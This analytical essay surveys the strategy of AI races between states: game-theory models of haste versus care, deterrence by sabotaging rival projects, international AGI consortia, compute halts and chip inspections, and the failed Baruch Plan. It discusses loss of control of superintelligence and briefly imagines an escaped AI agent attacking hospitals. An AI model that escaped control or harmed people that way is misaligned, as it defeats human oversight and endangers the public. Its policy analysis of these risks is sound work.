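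They also think a controlled superintelligence could destroy the democracy it was meant to defend. The few people in charge of it would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies. A race increases this danger because the project has to move quickly and in secret, with little public oversight. Amodei's demand that democracies restrain their own use of AI responds to this danger, but it requires someone who can enforce the restraint against the people who control the AI.

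### Does a large lead avoid the trap?

Suppose a country's AI has to be 64 times as capable as a rival's, on some measure, to be decisive. Reaching that advantage takes six doublings. A country two years ahead has it if capability doubles every four months, which leaves some time to study each new system. With a lead of two months, capability would have to double every ten days. With a lead of six and a half months, near current estimates of the American lead over China, it would have to double about every 33 days.

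Katzke and Futerman link a decisive advantage to a rapid, hard-to-control burst of progress. This link is strong when the lead is short but weakens as the lead grows. It mostly holds at today's lead, unless a much smaller advantage would be decisive. They think one country is less likely to pull away gradually, because the countries falling behind would see it coming and could intervene, and because gradual benefits tend to spread across borders.

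A large lead therefore reduces one danger and may increase another. It gives the leader time for safety work, as Aschenbrenner says, but the follower can also see that it will lose unless it acts, which removes one of its few reasons to wait. A leader with time to spare could guard against concentrated power by holding public debates and letting courts inspect the project, but no foreign rival would be able to check what it does.

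Katzke and Futerman say that the United States can follow its more common policy of staying ahead of China in technology generally without racing to superintelligence. Somebody persuaded by *The Manhattan Trap* could still support chip controls and better security at AI companies, as long as the government didn't also announce that it was racing to superintelligence.

Mateusz asks what the United States would do with a lead that was large but not decisive. It didn't launch a nuclear strike on Moscow in the 1950s, when it was well ahead, or attack Pyongyang in the early 2000s. Its wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq showed how hard it is to impose a government even on a much weaker country. He argues that there is no point in racing for superior power if the United States won't use it against China.

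That conclusion goes too far. A lead can have defensive value if it stops someone else from dominating, and Amodei's offer to share benefits doesn't require attacking anyone. But Mateusz is right that most supporters of racing don't say what happens after their side gets ahead. Amodei says more than most, but even his plan needs China to stay behind long enough for the coalition to win over much of the world. A lead of six or seven months doesn't seem long enough for that.

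### What if China won't stop?

In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark rejects the entente as fundamentally flawed and against American security interests, whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences. He argues, in a passage that Mateusz quotes, that if the West pursues the plan, China almost certainly will too, and both will cut corners. Tegmark and the December 2024 comparison of strategies call this a "suicide race", in which both sides lose if either one finishes.

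The objection depends heavily on how likely loss of control is. If it is fairly unlikely, a government might accept the risk to keep a rival from winning. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States is about to develop superintelligence and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. It thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States holds back, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction. It goes ahead because that carries the lower risk.

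The calculation is different for humanity as a whole. If a Chinese project also had a 10 per cent chance of losing control, American restraint would reduce the risk of extinction from 10 per cent to 0.2 × 0.1, or 2 per cent. The example also leaves out war. If going ahead first carried a 15 per cent chance of a war that the government considered equally bad, the total risk of disaster would be 1 − (0.85 × 0.9), or 23.5 per cent, and holding back would be the better choice even for a purely self-interested United States.

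American policy could also change the 20 per cent. Mateusz found in early 2025 that the Chinese Communist Party seemed mainly interested in particular applications of AI, and that AI was one of its many priorities. If the United States rushed to build superintelligence first, it could prompt China to start competing. But if China will build superintelligence whatever the United States does, the United States can't prevent Tegmark's catastrophe by stopping alone. His argument supports both countries stopping much better than it supports only one doing so.

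### What formal models show

Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, can show when a race becomes dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents an early model in which teams trade safety for speed. How much safety they give up depends on how many teams there are, how much they dislike seeing another team win, and what they know about each other.

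Suppose two equal teams each choose to be careful or hasty. The chance of disaster is 10 per cent if a careful team wins and 40 per cent if a hasty team wins. When both make the same choice, each wins half the time, but a hasty team beats a careful one 80 per cent of the time. Each team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. The less a team values a safe victory by the other, the more hostile the two are, and a value of 0 means that losing is as bad as a disaster.

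If that value is 0.5, a hasty team facing a careful one has an expected payoff of 0.57 (0.8 × 0.6 × 1 from winning plus 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.5 from losing). If it stayed careful, it would expect 0.68. The table gives one team's payoff in each situation.

| Value of the other team's safe victory | Both careful | Hasty against careful | Careful against hasty | Both hasty | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
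| 0 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.30 | Always hasty |
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.45 | Same as the other team |
| 0.8 | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.54 | Always careful |

In the top row, both teams choose haste and get 0.30, although both would have done better with care. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The middle row is a trust dilemma, which has two stable outcomes, and each team will be careful only if it expects the other to be. The technology is the same in every row, and the only change down the table is that the teams mind losing less.

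Teams find it harder to stay careful when there are more of them. If each values a rival's safe victory at 0.25, two careful teams have no reason to rush, because rushing would cut a team's payoff from 0.56 to 0.53. With a third equal team, and a rushing team still four times as likely to win as each careful one, rushing would raise the payoff from 0.45 to 0.48.

A lead makes care more attractive. Even if haste guaranteed victory and the leader placed no value on a rival's success, it would do better to be careful as long as care gave it more than a two-thirds chance of winning, because 2/3 × 0.9 equals 1 × 0.6. This supports Aschenbrenner's claim that a healthy lead is good for safety. But the leader has to believe it is ahead. Consider a developer that thinks it is equally likely to be far ahead or level with a hasty rival. If it is far ahead, it wins 90 per cent of the time with care and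 always with haste. Overall, care is worth 0.50 and haste 0.45, so it chooses care. If it discovers that the race is level, it will switch to haste. Openness between rivals, which Kreps hopes will prevent wars, could therefore make developers less careful in a close race.

Katzke and Futerman think that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. (Their table fits this description only if the column player's payoff comes first.) If *p* is the chance that the other side holds back, holding back is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). On these numbers, a government needs very little trust in the other side, because holding back is better whenever *p* is above 1/9 (about 11 per cent).

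The result depends on two of the payoffs. If holding back alone is worth −10 instead of 0, *p* has to exceed 58 per cent. If racing alone is also worth 8 instead of 2, *p* has to exceed 85 per cent. And if racing alone is worth more than 10, no amount of trust is enough, because the game is then a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman are right that verification needn't be perfect when an agreement is much better than a race. But they also assume that the loser would be at the winner's mercy, which suggests a very low payoff for holding back alone, unless the race itself is about as bad.

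Other papers model why developers race towards something they fear. Tan's *The Suicide Region* notes that the United States and China are speeding up, even though a standard result in finance is that investors should wait when uncertainty is extreme. It models the race as one in which each side moves early to pre-empt the other. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study competing firms, which race when the market is above a critical size even though they expect achieving AGI to do them more harm than good. In their model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes AGI more dangerous depends on whether the market is above or below that size.

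*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study (Root, 2026), starts with a one-off prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but each side does better by choosing sabotage whatever its rival does, so both choose it. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might provide, repeated rounds of play, and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike, and each addition makes the competition worse.

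The result for repeated rounds is surprising, because repetition usually helps people cooperate. Suppose each side gets 3 a round if both cooperate and 1 if both sabotage. A side that betrays a cooperative partner gets 5 once, and the two sabotage each other in every later round. Cooperation can then last as long as the chance of another round is at least 50 per cent. A breakthrough that could end the contest at any moment lowers that chance, and with it the value of a good reputation. This may partly explain why repetition doesn't help in Root's model.

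Root's final version adds risks that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse, misaligned AI and the spread of dangerous capabilities. These risks could create conditions for the countries to cooperate to stop that spread. Root starts from a different game than Katzke and Futerman, but in both accounts a shared danger gives rivals a reason to hold back. That holds only if governments believe the danger is real, and a government that thinks it can control superintelligence will still consider it worth racing for.

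## Could the threat of sabotage keep rivals in check?

A race to superintelligence could provoke the losing side into attacking. Hendrycks and colleagues want this danger to deter anyone from starting one. In what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), rivals sabotage a state's aggressive bid for dominance through AI before it succeeds, using anything from covert interference to open attack. A government that expects this has little reason to make the bid. Hendrycks and colleagues think rivals already have both the motive and the means, so MAIM roughly describes the position the great powers are in now.

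Hendrycks and colleagues combine deterrence with nonproliferation, which means keeping terrorists from getting AI that could help them make weapons, and with competitiveness, which means using AI to strengthen a country's economy and armed forces. The United States and China can agree on nonproliferation even if they agree on little else. Because deterrence applies only to bids for dominance, both can keep building useful AI. Hendrycks and colleagues reject an American project to monopolise superintelligence, which would break the arrangement.

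### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

MAIM relies on pre-emption because a rival with superintelligence might be able to prevent any retaliation. A country that can retaliate after a nuclear attack, by contrast, can wait until it is certain that one has happened. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They think critics are wrong to judge it by nuclear standards, since it doesn't require an arsenal that survives an attack, and sabotage can ruin a project even if nobody can tell who did it.

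That answers some of the criticism, but it also shows why MAIM is harder, because a government has to act on an estimate of what its rival is about to achieve. If the government waits for proof, it may be too late to act, but if it acts on a wrong estimate, it will have attacked a nuclear power needlessly.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) sets out seven conditions for successful deterrence, and Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* lists seven features that make nuclear deterrence work. Most of the items on the two lists fit under five conditions.

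| Condition | Nuclear deterrence | Deterrence by sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Each side can see what the other is doing | Satellites and radar detect a launch | Data centres are visible, but the abilities of the models inside are not |
| Both know what crosses the line | A nuclear attack | A gradual move towards automated AI research |
| The threatened action would work | Some weapons would almost certainly survive and get through | Sabotage may only cause a delay |
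| The other side believes the threat | A country would be answering an attack on itself | A country would have to strike first, at what most people consider ordinary research |
| The response stays limited | It doesn't, which is why it deters | It has to, or sabotage could start a war |

### Can rivals see enough, soon enough?

According to Hendrycks and Khoja, frontier data centres are so large and give off so much heat that their owners can't easily put them underground. Intelligence agencies also routinely spy on rivals' technology. But AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than MAIM's proponents acknowledge. MIRI points out that even developers can't predict how good their next model will be at finding software flaws, and a foreign government has to make such judgements through spies. *Superintelligence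 and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) warns that two rivals could go to war because each misjudges the balance of power and thinks it has a good chance of winning.

Hendrycks and colleagues say that the threat of sabotage would give a state the leverage to demand inspections. MIRI finds this circular, because the threat is supposed to respond to something the state can't see until inspections begin. A state could instead threaten ordinary data centres or assets unrelated to AI, but that is closer to blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, and that MAIM at least recommends doing something about it. This is a fair defence of the recommendation, but it doesn't show that deterrence would work before anyone has followed it.

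The proposed red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research fully autonomously. Developers approach this line gradually. By Anthropic's measure, Claude already leads about a quarter of the company's AI research, and it isn't obvious at what percentage Beijing should object. Deterrence theorists call this kind of gradual advance salami slicing, because each step is too small to justify an attack.

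Hendrycks and Khoja answer that vague limits can still deter. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested what counts as sufficient. The comparison is limited, since a national blackout is unmistakable, whereas companies release better AI models all the time. In the IAPS memo *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney suggests that minor sabotage could show where the limit is and leave time to negotiate before anything worse happens.

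Rivals also need time to act. Barnett and Scher define "breakout time" as the time a country needs to advance secretly beyond permitted AI. If a rival takes six weeks to notice, six to decide and four to respond, breakout has to take more than 16 weeks. MIRI notes that recursive AI self-improvement might be too quick for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections have it taking months to years, and that inspections would allow earlier limits with a wider safety margin. But if progress is too slow, there may be nothing to deter, because nobody gets far enough ahead to dominate.

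### Is a delay enough?

Hendrycks and Khoja think states can disrupt frontier AI because it depends on concentrated hardware and fragile supply chains, and because security at most labs is lax. MIRI thinks sabotage would probably only slow a project down, since developers can restore an earlier copy of a model. Wildeford and Delaney add that developers can rebuild data centres, move training elsewhere or spread it over many sites.

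Two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, give the sceptics some support. According to MIRI, the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other in secret, and both kept progressing, but more slowly. The essay reports that even unrestricted sabotage had not yet halted AI development in the games its author had seen, though it notes that the sample is limited. A game's outcome also depends on how well its designers assume sabotage works.

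Whether a delay is enough depends on its purpose. If China wants to preserve a balance of power, it only has to keep the gap small. A six-month setback would remove most of an American lead of six or seven months, provided that China kept advancing meanwhile. If each side slows the other equally, as could happen in the exercises, the gap might not shrink at all. If the aim is to prevent loss of control, a delay only helps if someone uses it to make AI safer. Threats are also no use after control is lost. *We’re all going to die*, an essay on international relations theory, points out that deterrence requires the capacity to hurt and asks whether AI can be deterred at all.

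RAND's Iskander Rehman and colleagues, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, raise another problem. A state loses much the same thing whether it stops its project or has it sabotaged, so it might as well try. Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to a government, the project costs 5, and sabotage stops it with probability *s*. Trying is then worth 100(1 − *s*) − 5, which is positive if *s* is below 95 per cent. If sabotage works half the time, trying is worth 45, so the rival has to threaten an additional loss of more than 90 to deter it, assuming that the rival can punish only a project that fails.

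For this reason MIRI expects MAIM to slide from denial, which makes an attempt fail, towards punishment, which does the rival wider damage and is more likely to escalate. It concedes that governments often dislike risk, so a high chance of losing a huge investment might deter them even when the expected gain exceeds the expected loss. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the threat is useful even against a determined state, because that state would have to divert resources from research to protection. If it also refused inspections and talks, it would reveal its intentions to its rivals.

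### Belief, escalation and striking early

Wildeford and Delaney see credibility as the biggest problem, because the United States could deter China from carrying out the sabotage. In its 2018 nuclear posture review, the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer to risk American dominance than to risk nuclear retaliation. Delaney also notes that many of China's past "final warnings" have not amounted to much, so Washington might assume that Beijing was bluffing.

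Hendrycks and Khoja regard sabotage as self-defence against a rival seeking total power. They expect others to accept this view as the stakes become clear, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Opinion may well change, but until it does, the threat can't deter much, and a government that sabotages a rival may look like an unprovoked aggressor.

A pre-emptive strategy also rewards moving early. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows why nuclear deterrence usually doesn't. In its model, a nuclear first strike is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds

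(*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*

Here *π* is the chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal, *D* is the damage from a nuclear war and *I* is the up-front cost of acting. If *D* is 1,000 and *I* is negligible, the prize has to exceed 9,000 when *π* is 10 per cent, but only about 111 when *π* is 90 per cent. Arsenals that can survive an attack keep *π* low, so waiting is safe. The paper assumes that a country that loses the race to AGI has no such protection, which gives it a reason to move first, perhaps by racing harder or by sabotaging its rival's project before it can be hardened or hidden.

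Countries with weak AI industries may be the most tempted to strike early, because they can't hope to catch up. Hendrycks and Khoja think Russia, for example, might prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. They present this as a danger of superintelligence in general, and say MAIM would reduce it by making each side's intentions clearer.

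In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, Kluth compares the AI race to a situation the nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling imagined, in which two enemies stand in a room full of petrol, each holding matches. Neither can credibly threaten to burn them both, but each can make an accidental fire more likely. Escalating sabotage would put pressure on a rival in much the same way, and it might work many times before it went wrong.

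### How likely is it?

Delaney estimates a 70 per cent chance that China will expect a unilateral American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If China does expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that Chinese sabotage will delay American AI by at least six months. If that happens, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that all three will happen.

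He describes the resulting 25 per cent as the chance that these dynamics slow AI by at least six months. But on his own definitions, sabotage alone has a 42 per cent chance (0.7 × 0.6) of doing that, and 25 per cent is the chance that it does so and the United States then gives way. That leaves a 17 per cent chance that the United States is attacked and doesn't back down, which is where the risk of escalation is greatest. The calculation also leaves out the best case for deterrence, in which the threat alone persuades the United States not to race.

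In April 2025 MIRI asked why, apart from export controls, no threats or sabotage aimed at stopping AI progress were already visible. One possible answer is that governments don't yet take superintelligence seriously enough. That may be changing. *We're all going to die* reports that China's state security minister recently described American AI as a serious risk to Chinese infrastructure, though this falls well short of a threat to stop American development. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, treats MAIM as an example of the hype about military AI. Secret sabotage would be hard to see from outside, so the public record can't settle the matter.

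### Visible and vulnerable

Someone could expect rivals to sabotage each other and still want to prevent it. Delaney suggests that a person who thinks AI can't be made safe without a long pause might accept some risk of war to get one, while a person who worries more about nuclear winter would put avoiding escalation first. Policies that support mutual deterrence often conflict with those that help one side win.

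| Decision | To keep rivals in check | To win the race |
|---|---|---|
| Where to put data centres | In remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people | In hardened or dispersed sites |
| How secure to make them | Secure against criminals and terrorists, but not against the most capable states | Secure against everyone |
| What to tell rivals | What the project is doing and which steps are off limits | Little about the project, but that it won't be used to crush them |
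| How to treat sabotage | As a warning that calls for negotiation | As an attack that calls for severe retaliation |

*AI Security Priorities* (2026) is on the racing side of the last row. It recommends that the United States deter theft and sabotage by committing to specific responses, such as economic sanctions. A racing country also has to convince its rivals that it won't abuse victory. Delaney suggests that the United States could forbid its AI from helping to overthrow foreign governments or letting anyone build a successor without the same rule, but he doubts that Washington would accept such strict limits.

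Security is the most awkward issue for supporters of MAIM. Barnett and Scher say that projects would have to be secure enough to stop dangerous AI from reaching terrorists, yet open enough for rival states to see and disrupt them. A foreign spy who can inspect a model may also be able to copy it, and every copy gives criminals another chance to steal it. In a comment under Wildeford and Delaney's article, a defender of MAIM argues that stealing a model is a form of sabotage, because it narrows the gap between states. Theft may help the balance of power, but it undermines nonproliferation if the thief guards the model badly. The right level of security is also getting harder to find, because AI that is good at hacking gives criminals abilities that only governments used to have.

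### From threats to inspections

Inspections could remove much of this conflict, since a developer could keep thieves out while letting agreed inspectors in. Arms control offers some precedents. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited missile defences that might have undermined nuclear deterrence, and the Treaty on Open Skies let countries fly reconnaissance missions over each other's territory. The United States has since left both treaties, so a government that accepts vulnerability today may change its mind later.

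Hendrycks and Khoja see deterrence as a natural route to a verified agreement, because the prospect of sabotage would give governments the strong reason they need to accept inspectors. They hope MAIM can hold off the most dangerous projects for some years while states build something more stable. Delaney thinks a lasting stand-off would need good verification, because otherwise each side would feel pressure to cheat first. He also expects that if China were worried enough to sabotage American AI, it would probably accept limits on its own AI, which would make it easier for Washington to agree.

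MIRI wants the limits to come much earlier, for example on advanced chip production or on the concentration of compute in data centres. Such limits are easier to monitor than limits on a model's abilities and leave more time to respond, but they would delay some of AI's benefits. Barnett and Scher add that countries could lengthen breakout times by dismantling some data centres, as they dismantled warships after the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. With enough monitoring, the arrangement would resemble their Off Switch. It would still need to restrict dangerous development itself, because two countries that had given up hope of dominating each other might keep rushing towards superintelligence for economic reasons. MIRI also warns that inspections won by coercion would need the utmost scrutiny, since a state with a secret project would have a strong incentive to show the inspectors a harmless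 one.

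## Could states agree to build AI together or to stop?

The inspections that supporters of deterrence hope for would require an agreement between governments. Governments could also agree to much less or much more than inspections. At a minimum, they could warn each other when something goes wrong. They could also adopt common safety rules, build powerful AI in one shared project, or stop developing it.

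| Level of cooperation | What each state gives up | What the others need to check |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing information about incidents | Some secrecy about its own failures | Very little |
| Common safety rules | Some speed, and the freedom to release models as it likes | That developers tested the models they really use and acted on the results |
| One shared project | Its own frontier projects, and sole control of the results | That no member runs a secret project or steals from the shared one |
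| A halt | More powerful AI, and any chance of winning the race | That nobody trains AI beyond the agreed limit |

Enemies can share information about incidents because a dishonest report does little damage. If China warned the United States that a Chinese AI agent had escaped and was attacking American hospitals, the Americans would lose almost nothing by checking. If China kept quiet, the Americans would be no worse off than without an agreement.

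Safety rules need more trust. If both countries promise to test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons, either could show inspectors a weaker model than the one its army uses. The rule would then slow down only the country that kept its promise.

A shared project is no easier to verify than a halt. Its members have to stop similar research everywhere else, or the project is just one more competitor, so they need the same checks as for a halt. They also have to protect the project's secrets from one another. A shared project is still easier to accept, because the research continues and promises the benefits of powerful AI.

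### One project for the whole world

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a single international institution with the exclusive right to develop advanced AI. Its members would enforce a moratorium on advanced AI development by anyone else. Companies could still build narrow AI, which does a particular job such as predicting protein shapes.

*Taking control* (2023) describes how MAGIC would work. Researchers from around the world would study how to control very powerful AI systems, in closed facilities with an isolated network, security clearances and strict rules on access. A global limit on the compute anyone else could use for training would prevent competition, so MAGIC wouldn't have to hurry. It would go ahead with an innovation only once world leaders and AI experts had decided it was safe and beneficial.

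The member states would support MAGIC collectively and share its benefits equitably, so no single company or government would own the results. The members would still have to agree on what "equitably" means. If every country joined, dividing the benefits by population would give India about 18 per cent and the United States about 4 per cent. Dividing them by economic output would give the United States about a quarter and India about 4 per cent.

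Hausenloy and colleagues don't address whether a moratorium is politically feasible. This is a large omission, because the United States would have to close its most valuable companies' frontier AI projects and hand the work to a body in which China, if it joined, would have a say.

### An AI version of Intelsat

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a project that Washington might find easier to accept. Its model is Intelsat, the international organisation that set up the first global network of communications satellites. The United States had most of the technology and dominated Intelsat at first, with about 61 per cent of the votes in 1964, but important decisions also needed support from other members holding at least 12.5 per cent.

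"Intelsat for AGI" would start with a small group of democratic countries. They would vote in proportion to their stakes in the project, and the United States would hold 52 per cent. Each country providing more than 1 per cent of the investment would be represented on the board of governors. The members would ban frontier training outside the project. Countries that didn't join would still receive a broad share of the benefits, which would give them a reason to cooperate.

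How much power the United States gets from 52 per cent of the votes depends on the voting rule. If a simple majority is enough, it can decide every vote alone, and the other members can do little more than advise. If major decisions need two-thirds, the others still can't outvote it, but it has to win over countries with almost 15 per cent of the votes, or nearly a third of those held by other members.

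Forethought wants to prevent any one country from controlling superintelligence, so it also proposes distributing control over the project's compute and model weights. This matters more than the votes, because if all the chips were in Texas, an American president who lost a vote could send the army to seize them.

Forethought expects this multilateral project to have more legitimacy than a purely American one and a lower risk of ending in dictatorship. A temporary monopoly would also let its members slow down and work on alignment. The United States might agree partly because it would share the costs with the other members. Forethought calls the proposal its tentative best guess, and its *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* doesn't claim that a multilateral project is the right approach.

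The most obvious difficulty is China, which wouldn't be a founding member. To Beijing, an American-led group of democracies that banned everyone else from frontier training would look much like an attempt to win the race. The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and in 1971 helped found its own organisation, Intersputnik. Two satellite networks can coexist without much harm, but a Chinese AGI project would end the monopoly that was supposed to give the group more time. The plan therefore needs either a long lead over China or an offer good enough to persuade China not to compete.

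Intelsat's later history is more encouraging. The United States held a majority of the votes under the interim agreements signed in 1964, but the permanent ones, which took effect in 1973, capped each member's share at 40 per cent. An AI project could also start with temporary rules and a date for renegotiating them. But the United States might be less willing to give up its majority in a project that had just built superintelligence than it was in a satellite company.

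### Building the switch before using it

Barnett and Scher want governments to build the Off Switch first and call a halt once there is enough political will. Governments would need to know where the advanced chips are, keep most of them in data centres that inspectors can monitor, have the legal power to stop a training run, and plan for emergencies.

The order makes sense because political will can appear much faster than institutions can be built. Within days of a serious AI accident, leaders might want to stop AI development. If nobody knew who had the chips, those leaders could only ask companies and rival governments to stop and hope they complied.

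But a chip register that would help enforce a halt would also help the United States enforce its export controls, so China might see the Off Switch as a way to hold it back. Governments might also use the Off Switch as an excuse to keep developing AI, telling voters that they can always stop later.

MIRI has since drafted an agreement for the halt, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits both training and dangerous research. An earlier draft treaty from outside MIRI, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), borrowed principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

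The draft bans any training run that uses more than 10^24 calculations, about a twentieth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, a 2023 model. Developers would have to declare runs between 10^22 and 10^24. People could keep using existing AI systems, but a separate limit would apply to training them further. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to be in a monitored facility.

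The limit of 16 chips has some basis in how long training takes. An H100 can do about 10^15 calculations a second, of which a training run might use 40 per cent. Sixteen of them would need about five years to reach 10^24 calculations, so inspectors could ignore small groups of chips, at least for a while.

According to the draft's notes, these numbers are best guesses that need further study, and governments would probably spread the provisions over several agreements and work out many details separately. The precedent is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which each country agreed its detailed inspection arrangements with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) instead of writing them into the treaty.

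### What inspectors could see

Frontier AI needs a lot of equipment that is hard to hide. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Inspectors could count the chips as they leave the factory and track them by serial number. A data centre with 100,000 H100 chips uses about 140 megawatts, including cooling, which is as much as roughly 100,000 American homes. Satellites can photograph the building and its power lines.

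It is harder to tell what the chips are doing, because the same ones can train a new model or answer customers' questions. But chips training a large model have to exchange huge amounts of data, so inspectors could hamper training much more than ordinary use by limiting the speed of the connections between groups of chips. They could also make operators keep records of their computations, then rerun random samples to see whether the results match.

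Sampling works well for registered chips. If a cheat uses 1 per cent of them for a banned training run, inspectors who check 300 at random have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of those chips. Sampling cannot find unregistered chips. Nuclear inspections had a similar gap. In the 1980s, Iraq belonged to the NPT and let inspectors into its declared nuclear sites while it secretly worked on enriching uranium elsewhere. Inspectors discovered how large the programme was only after the 1991 Gulf War.

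Whether hidden chips matter depends on how long a secret project would take. Suppose training a dangerous AI system takes 10^27 calculations with today's methods, though nobody knows the real figure. The table shows how long the project would take with different numbers of hidden H100s and different training efficiencies.

| Hidden chips | Today's methods | 10 times as efficient | 100 times as efficient |
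|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 79 years | 8 years | 9.5 months |
| 10,000 | 8 years | 9.5 months | 29 days |
| 100,000 | 9.5 months | 29 days | 3 days |

Ten thousand chips would use about 14 megawatts, which a country could disguise as the power use of an ordinary factory. Inspectors would have years to find the chips with today's training methods, but a month if training became 100 times as efficient.

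This is why MIRI's draft restricts research as well as compute. A ban on research is much harder to check than a limit on compute, since a few people with good ideas and a modest number of chips can make progress in secret. Inspectors would have to rely on interviews, whistleblowers and spies. The ban would still slow research a great deal, because most researchers would change jobs, investors would leave, and nobody could publish new methods.

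Dispersed compute would also make an agreement harder to enforce. Developers can already spread a training run over several data centres, and methods that need less communication would let them use many smaller sites. Satellites would detect fewer of these sites, and limits on connection speeds would do less to prevent training across them. Reinforcement learning is hard to spot too, because a model attempting practice tasks looks much like one in ordinary use.

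So a halt would be easiest to verify soon, while training still takes huge numbers of chips, but governments are more likely to want one later, when the danger is clearer. MIRI's draft similarly says that its provisions would be technically sufficient now but could become less so as AI advances.

The strength of the objection that some states would cheat therefore depends on the technology. For an agreement to work, other states need to detect only large violations, early enough to respond before one produces dangerous AI. That looks achievable for projects with 100,000 hidden chips and today's methods. It would become doubtful after a few years of rapid progress in efficiency, unless the ban on research worked.

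### Lost benefits, abuse of power and a ban without end

A halt would also delay any benefits of powerful AI, particularly in medicine. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would halve that number immediately, a ten-year halt would lead to 300 million more deaths, or nearly 4 per cent of everyone alive. This assumption is very optimistic, since new drugs need trials and factories. Even on that assumption, and counting only people alive today, a halt would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of human extinction by more than about 4 percentage points.

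On these figures, someone who thinks the total risk is 1 per cent should oppose such a halt, while Barnett and Scher, who expect loss of control by default, should support it. The level of risk that would justify a halt is lower if one also cares about future generations, or if AI would save fewer lives than assumed here. The proposals preserve some of AI's benefits by keeping today's systems in use or, in MAGIC's case, by allowing narrow AI, which might provide many of the medical benefits.

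Another fear is that an authority strong enough to enforce the rules would abuse its power. This is a serious problem for MAGIC, because whoever took control of the world's only advanced AI project would face no rival AI. Dividing control between countries would help, but AI systems could make it easier for one group to outmanoeuvre the others.

Inspectors verifying a halt would have no superintelligence to misuse, but they could still be intrusive, especially if a ban on research led them to watch scientists. States could limit the inspectors' power by copying the IAEA, whose inspectors report violations while governments and the UN Security Council decide how to respond. An AI inspectorate built this way couldn't rule the world. But it also couldn't do much about a great power that broke the rules, so enforcement would again depend on sanctions or threats from other states.

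Critics also worry that a halt would never end, because no one could prove that powerful AI was safe. A temporary agreement can become indefinite, as the NPT did in 1995 when its members extended its original 25-year term.

How long the halt lasts depends heavily on the rule for ending it. One frightened government can block development forever if every major power has to agree before it resumes, while one impatient government can end the halt if every power has to agree to renew it. Suppose there are two powers, and at each renewal each has an independent 90 per cent chance of wanting to continue. The halt then has an 81 per cent chance of surviving one renewal and a 35 per cent chance of surviving five. A halt that needs unanimous renewal is therefore more likely to end too early than to last forever.

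### Why the Baruch Plan failed

The United States once offered to put its most dangerous technology under international control. In March 1946 a group of American officials and scientists proposed an authority that would own the world's uranium mines and most important nuclear plants. The authority would also do research, because inspectors who fell behind the science wouldn't know what to look for. Its plants would be spread across many countries, so if one government seized those on its territory, the others would be warned and would have plants on their own territory.

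MAGIC closely resembles this idea. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the United Nations that June, added swift punishment for violations, with no country able to veto it.

The United States and the Soviet Union couldn't agree on who should go first. The Americans would give up their bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviets wanted a ban on nuclear weapons and the destruction of existing ones before they accepted controls, and they insisted on keeping their veto. The Soviets could have refused inspections once the Americans had disarmed, while inspections before disarmament would have shown the Americans where Soviet industry was when they still had the bomb.

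Neither government behaved as if it expected the plan to succeed. The United States tested two atomic bombs in the Pacific that July, and Stalin's scientists were already working on a bomb of their own. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan was never adopted, because it couldn't take effect without Soviet consent.

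Talks on AI would also raise the question of who goes first. The United States would prefer China to accept inspections while the chip controls stay in place, and China would want the controls lifted first. A government that expects to catch up soon, as Stalin's did in 1946, also has little reason to accept a deal that freezes its rival's lead.

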